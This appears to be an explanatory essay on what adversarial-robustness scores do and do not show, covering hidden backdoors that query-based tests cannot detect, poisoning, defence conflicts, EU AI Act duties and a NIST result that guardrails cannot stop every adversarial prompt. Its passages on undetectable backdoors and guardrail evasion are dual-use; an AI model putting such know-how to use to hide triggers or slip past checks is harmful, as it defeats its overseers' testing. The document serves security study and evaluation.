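$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\text{“cat”} & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger}\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The trigger is a small checkerboard of pure black and white pixels in one corner. The test lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of its range. That is enough to produce the checkerboard only in an image that almost has one already. If no test image is that close, $f$ and $g$ give the same answer to every test image under every allowed alteration. Both models then score 73.71 per cent, and any certificate for $g$ on those images is also valid for $f$. But anyone who pastes in the checkerboard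 still gets "cat" every time.

Someone who reads the code would find this rule. But a network can also learn such behaviour from poisoned data, as Weng and colleagues' adversarially trained networks did, and then the code contains no such rule. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case, a 2022 construction by Shafi Goldwasser's group that uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor. No observer with realistic computing power can distinguish the backdoored model from the original by querying it. A robustness test that relies on queries must therefore give both models nearly the same score, since otherwise the test would distinguish them.

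### How far a score carries over

By definition, a robustness score applies only to its threat model. It is an open question whether robustness against small changes carries over to other changes in practice. If it does, the score could be a useful sign of broader robustness.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the small-change problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might generalise. In practice, the best solutions came from training directly on the robustness measure, and they did not seem to generalise.

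Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which nobody had then broken within its own $\ell_\infty$ budget, against attacks outside that budget. When they changed only background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit easy to read, the model's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle and position, which requires no knowledge of the model. The median number of queries before an error was six.

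Later tests under other norms, with patches and with rotations, also suggest that protection against one kind of attack does not reliably extend to others, although some protection carries over, for instance to changes in colour or brightness. A developer who wants to rely on this wider protection has to test for it.

### Whether real attackers make small changes

Most defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed used the same rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random and may change it slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations that fit these rules and sorted what they found by what the attacker has to preserve:

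| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. |
| A payload | A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, or malware has to keep working. |
| An unsuspicious appearance | Someone on a banned list walks past cameras and guards in disguise. |
| The content of a particular item | A pirate streams a boxing match that viewers still want to watch. |
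| Near-identity with a particular item | They found no convincing example. |

The usual test is closest to the last row. In the other rows, the attacker may benefit from a subtle change but doesn't need one. For example, viewers of a pirated match will put up with cropping or a recording of a television screen.

The most common example in the literature was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no expertise and always stops the classifier from detecting the sign. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to handle a missing one safely anyway. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras would do better with a spray that overexposes the number plate than with a subtle alteration, because a misread plate may go to a human reviewer.

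They call these examples sketches, based on an incomplete understanding of each system. But the real cases described earlier, such as the masks shown to ID.me and the cropped and blurred images on phishing pages, fit their argument well. Protecting photographs from scrapers is a real use that does need nearly invisible changes, but those changes act during training, so a robustness test at the point of use doesn't measure their effect.

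Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier. An attacker picking unaltered images at random would need about 20 attempts on average against Hou and Liu's ordinary network, but only about 6 against the one they adversarially trained at 8/255.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others on this point and wrote a separate subsection. Goodfellow argues that it matters for security how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it on other models. On an undefended network, a one-step attack finds an error near almost any image, which is more useful to an attacker than a few scattered mistakes. Developers should therefore estimate how often attackers will be present. In one comparison Goodfellow cites, a defended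 model was the better choice only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

Which view fits depends on whether the attacker needs a particular input to succeed. A spammer who only needs to get some advertisement through can exploit a filter's ordinary errors, but someone trying to post one particular banned photograph has to alter it unless the filter already misses it.

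### Whether one property could block every attack

Robust accuracy measures a classifier's accuracy only on inputs close to the test images. Robustness could also mean giving the correct answer to every possible input. A classifier with that property would resist evasion, poisoning and backdoors, since all three aim to cause wrong answers, but nobody knows how to build one or test for it.

Even that perfect classifier could leak information. The two-feature classifier's correct answers revealed its weights, and a model that classifies every input correctly may still assign higher confidence to its training records than to other records.

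Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, also cover weight attacks, in which someone changes the stored model's weights after deployment, for instance on a device. A robustness score measured before the change no longer describes the model in use. One remedy is to compute a fingerprint of the approved weights and regularly check the deployed weights against it. Their table of defences for image classifiers has 15 entries across five stages, from preparing the data to answering queries, and adversarial training is one of them. The table doesn't include defences against privacy attacks or model extraction. They warn that when researchers evaluate each defence separately, a claimed guarantee can be one-sided or even misleading.

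### When the score is still useful

Supporters of robustness scores have three good replies, each of which holds under certain conditions.

Robustness to adversarial examples sometimes helps against other attacks. It does so most reliably when the other attack also consists of input changes that the training covers, as with Tao and colleagues' correctly labelled poisons and most of Gao and colleagues' backdoors. But adversarial training can also strengthen a patch backdoor or make membership inference easier. A model can have the same robustness score in either case, so the developer has to measure its resistance to the other attack as well.

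Evasion may be the only realistic threat to a system if the developer controls the data, code and weights, the training data is not private, and a copy of the model is worth little. A system that detects pirated broadcasts might meet these conditions if its owner trained it on their own videos and pirates can only upload files. Robustness would then be central to its security. But pirates would crop the video, add borders or film a screen, and the usual score measures robustness to pixel noise rather than to these changes.

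The third reply is that a narrow measure is better than a vague one. This is right for research and for comparing similar models. Others can check a result when the budget and attack are stated, but they can't test a developer's bare claim that a model is "secure". Gilmer and colleagues accept that clear rules made follow-up research easier. Those rules also helped researchers find mistakes. Three papers by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye showed that 18 defences in total were less robust than their designers had reported.

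A bad score is also more informative than a good one. If a model's robust accuracy is 44 per cent, an attacker who can carry out the tested attack gets a wrong answer on 56 per cent of inputs, and having other attacks available can only raise that figure. This holds only if the attacker has the access that the test allowed, which is often full knowledge of the weights. A wrong answer may also do no harm if another part of the system catches it, as in a car that copes with missing signs.

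### Defences that interfere with one another

If a developer adds a separate defence for each attack, good results for each defence alone do not guarantee a good result for the combination, because defences can weaken each other.

In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) combined methods for proving ownership of a model or dataset with differentially private training and with defences against evasion. Several of the pairs conflicted, and even after relaxing the settings, they found no balance at which both protections worked well.

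Adversarial training and private training can both interfere with checks of who owns a model, perhaps because many of these checks depend on unusual behaviour. An owner can plant a harmless backdoor as a watermark, so that the model gives distinctive answers to secret inputs. Adversarial training discourages a model from changing its answer when an input changes slightly, and private training limits what it can learn from a few unusual examples, so either can make a watermark harder to plant or recognise.

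In *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023), Vasisht Duddu, Szyller and Asokan conjectured more generally that overfitting and memorization underlie many of these side effects, and used this idea to organise earlier findings on security, privacy and fairness. The conjecture fits the results on membership inference, where robust models that overfitted less also leaked less. Model inversion is harder to explain, since Torp and colleagues found that it does not depend on memorization.

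Głuch and colleagues studied the conflict between watermarks and defences mathematically. They proved that every learning task in their framework allows at least one of three things:

- A watermark. The owner can train an accurate model and produce secret queries that look like ordinary data. Anyone who takes the model, and has limited computing power, answers many of these queries wrongly, while someone who trains a model from scratch with enough computation answers them well.
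- An adversarial defence. The developer can train an accurate model that, for any batch of queries from an attacker with limited computing power, either gets most answers right or raises an alarm. It rarely raises an alarm on ordinary data.
- A transferable attack. The attacker can produce queries that look like ordinary data but cause many errors in any model that a defender with limited resources could train.

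Roughly, if no defence exists, the attacker can find queries that are hard to answer and hard to recognise. These queries can serve as a watermark if they are hard to answer only for someone using the owner's model, and they form a transferable attack if they are hard to answer for everyone.

Głuch and colleagues also construct tasks that allow both a watermark and a defence, so the two do not always conflict. Their rule of thumb is that if a defence exists and the attacker can use $T$ units of computation, about $T^2$ units are enough for the defender, up to constant factors. Against an attacker with a million units, on the order of a trillion would be enough.

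The theorem has practical limits. It covers only tasks with two labels and a fixed data distribution, and only attacks whose queries look like ordinary data, which excludes most stickers and patches. It also doesn't identify which of the three a given task allows. Its definition of a defence is broader than the one robust accuracy measures, because the model may refuse to answer a suspicious batch.

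Developers therefore need to test all the defences together. If a company measures robust accuracy on one version of a model, the privacy guarantee on a second and the watermark on a third, the product that combines all three defences may match none of those results.

### What the EU AI Act requires

EU law already treats the main attacks separately. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment or medical devices. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

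- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of ready-made components used in training;
- adversarial examples, or model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

A robust accuracy score is evidence about only the third item, evasion. The terms are also easy to confuse, because Article 15 discusses robustness mainly as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so a developer need not give every attack equal effort. But a good result on evasion does not replace work on a relevant poisoning risk.

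These duties do not apply yet. They are currently due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

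Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A developer who follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's updated note *AI Act* (2025). So it is unclear which robustness tests, if any, will count as evidence of compliance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models.

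### NIST's proof about guardrails

NIST has warned that no foolproof method exists for protecting AI systems, SecurityWeek reports. In June 2026, the agency announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, who was lead author on NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks, and appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

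Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses "guardrails" broadly, for filters, monitoring, access rules and alignment training. The proof represents them as a checker $C$, which receives a statement $T$ and a proposed proof $p$, and returns 1 only if $p$ proves $T$. The main theorem assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computation. For any checker, there is a true statement $T$ about the forbidden prompts such that

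$$C(T,p)\neq 1 \quad \text{for every } p$$

The statement in the proof is "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt. It is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts, since there are only finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits. Suppose a program searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some $x$, and then outputs that $x$. Writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, so if $n$ is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. It would then output $x$ despite being shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts the proof the checker accepted. The checker can therefore never accept a proof of the statement for any $x$. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

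The unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. The theorem therefore does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to that conclusion as stated, although it makes the system useless. An impossibility result would have to require the system to answer legitimate requests, and this theorem has no such condition.

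A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect guardrail. Vassilev notes that Earth does not have enough resources to test every possible prompt, which is a serious practical obstacle but a different one from Gödel's.

The record of jailbreaks and prompt injections is enough to support NIST's advice, even without the proof. The agency recommends continually searching for new attacks and updating defences against those found, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. In the formula at the start of this section, that means making $V p_i$ smaller than $c_i$ for every attack, including those a robustness test leaves out.

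### What a security claim should state

An honest claim about robustness includes enough detail for readers to judge which attacks it covers. The version of Li and colleagues' malware detector trained on MalGuise attacks made from the latest month's files is a good example.

| Part of the claim | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The method and what the attacker wants | MalGuise alters malware so that the detector calls it harmless. |
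| Access | What the attacker knows and can reach | The attacker sees the detector's scores but not its weights. |
| Budget | The allowed changes and the number of attempts | The attacker may reroute function calls and add instructions, and the program must still work. The claim should also give a query limit. |
| Test | The data, the result and the performance without an attack | On the following months' malware, 5.1 per cent of attacks succeeded. The detector caught 70.0 per cent of unaltered malware. |
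| Remaining routes | Attacks that still work or that nobody has tested | PGD on the image version of a file succeeded every time. The figures do not cover poisoned training files, planted triggers or copying of the model. |

The figure of 5.1 per cent does not measure the detector's overall security. As the other entries show, the detector misses almost a third of undisguised malware, so many attackers would not need MalGuise.

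The test should use adaptive attacks on the finished system. Gilmer and colleagues suggest looking for cases where a model appears more robust against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one, so such a result means the test is incomplete. They also ask researchers whose defence lowers clean accuracy to explain why the intended use can tolerate the loss.

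A result of zero successful attacks should be reported with the number of trials. Anthropic reported no successes in 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the model will face, the same attacker's true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and a different attacker could succeed more often.

Robustness claims most often leave out the remaining attack routes. Listing a route as "not tested" is acceptable, because a buyer then knows where to ask for other evidence, such as records of where the training data came from, a fingerprint of the approved weights or a measured limit on membership inference. The claim also needs a date and a model version, because further training can change the results and attackers keep finding new methods.
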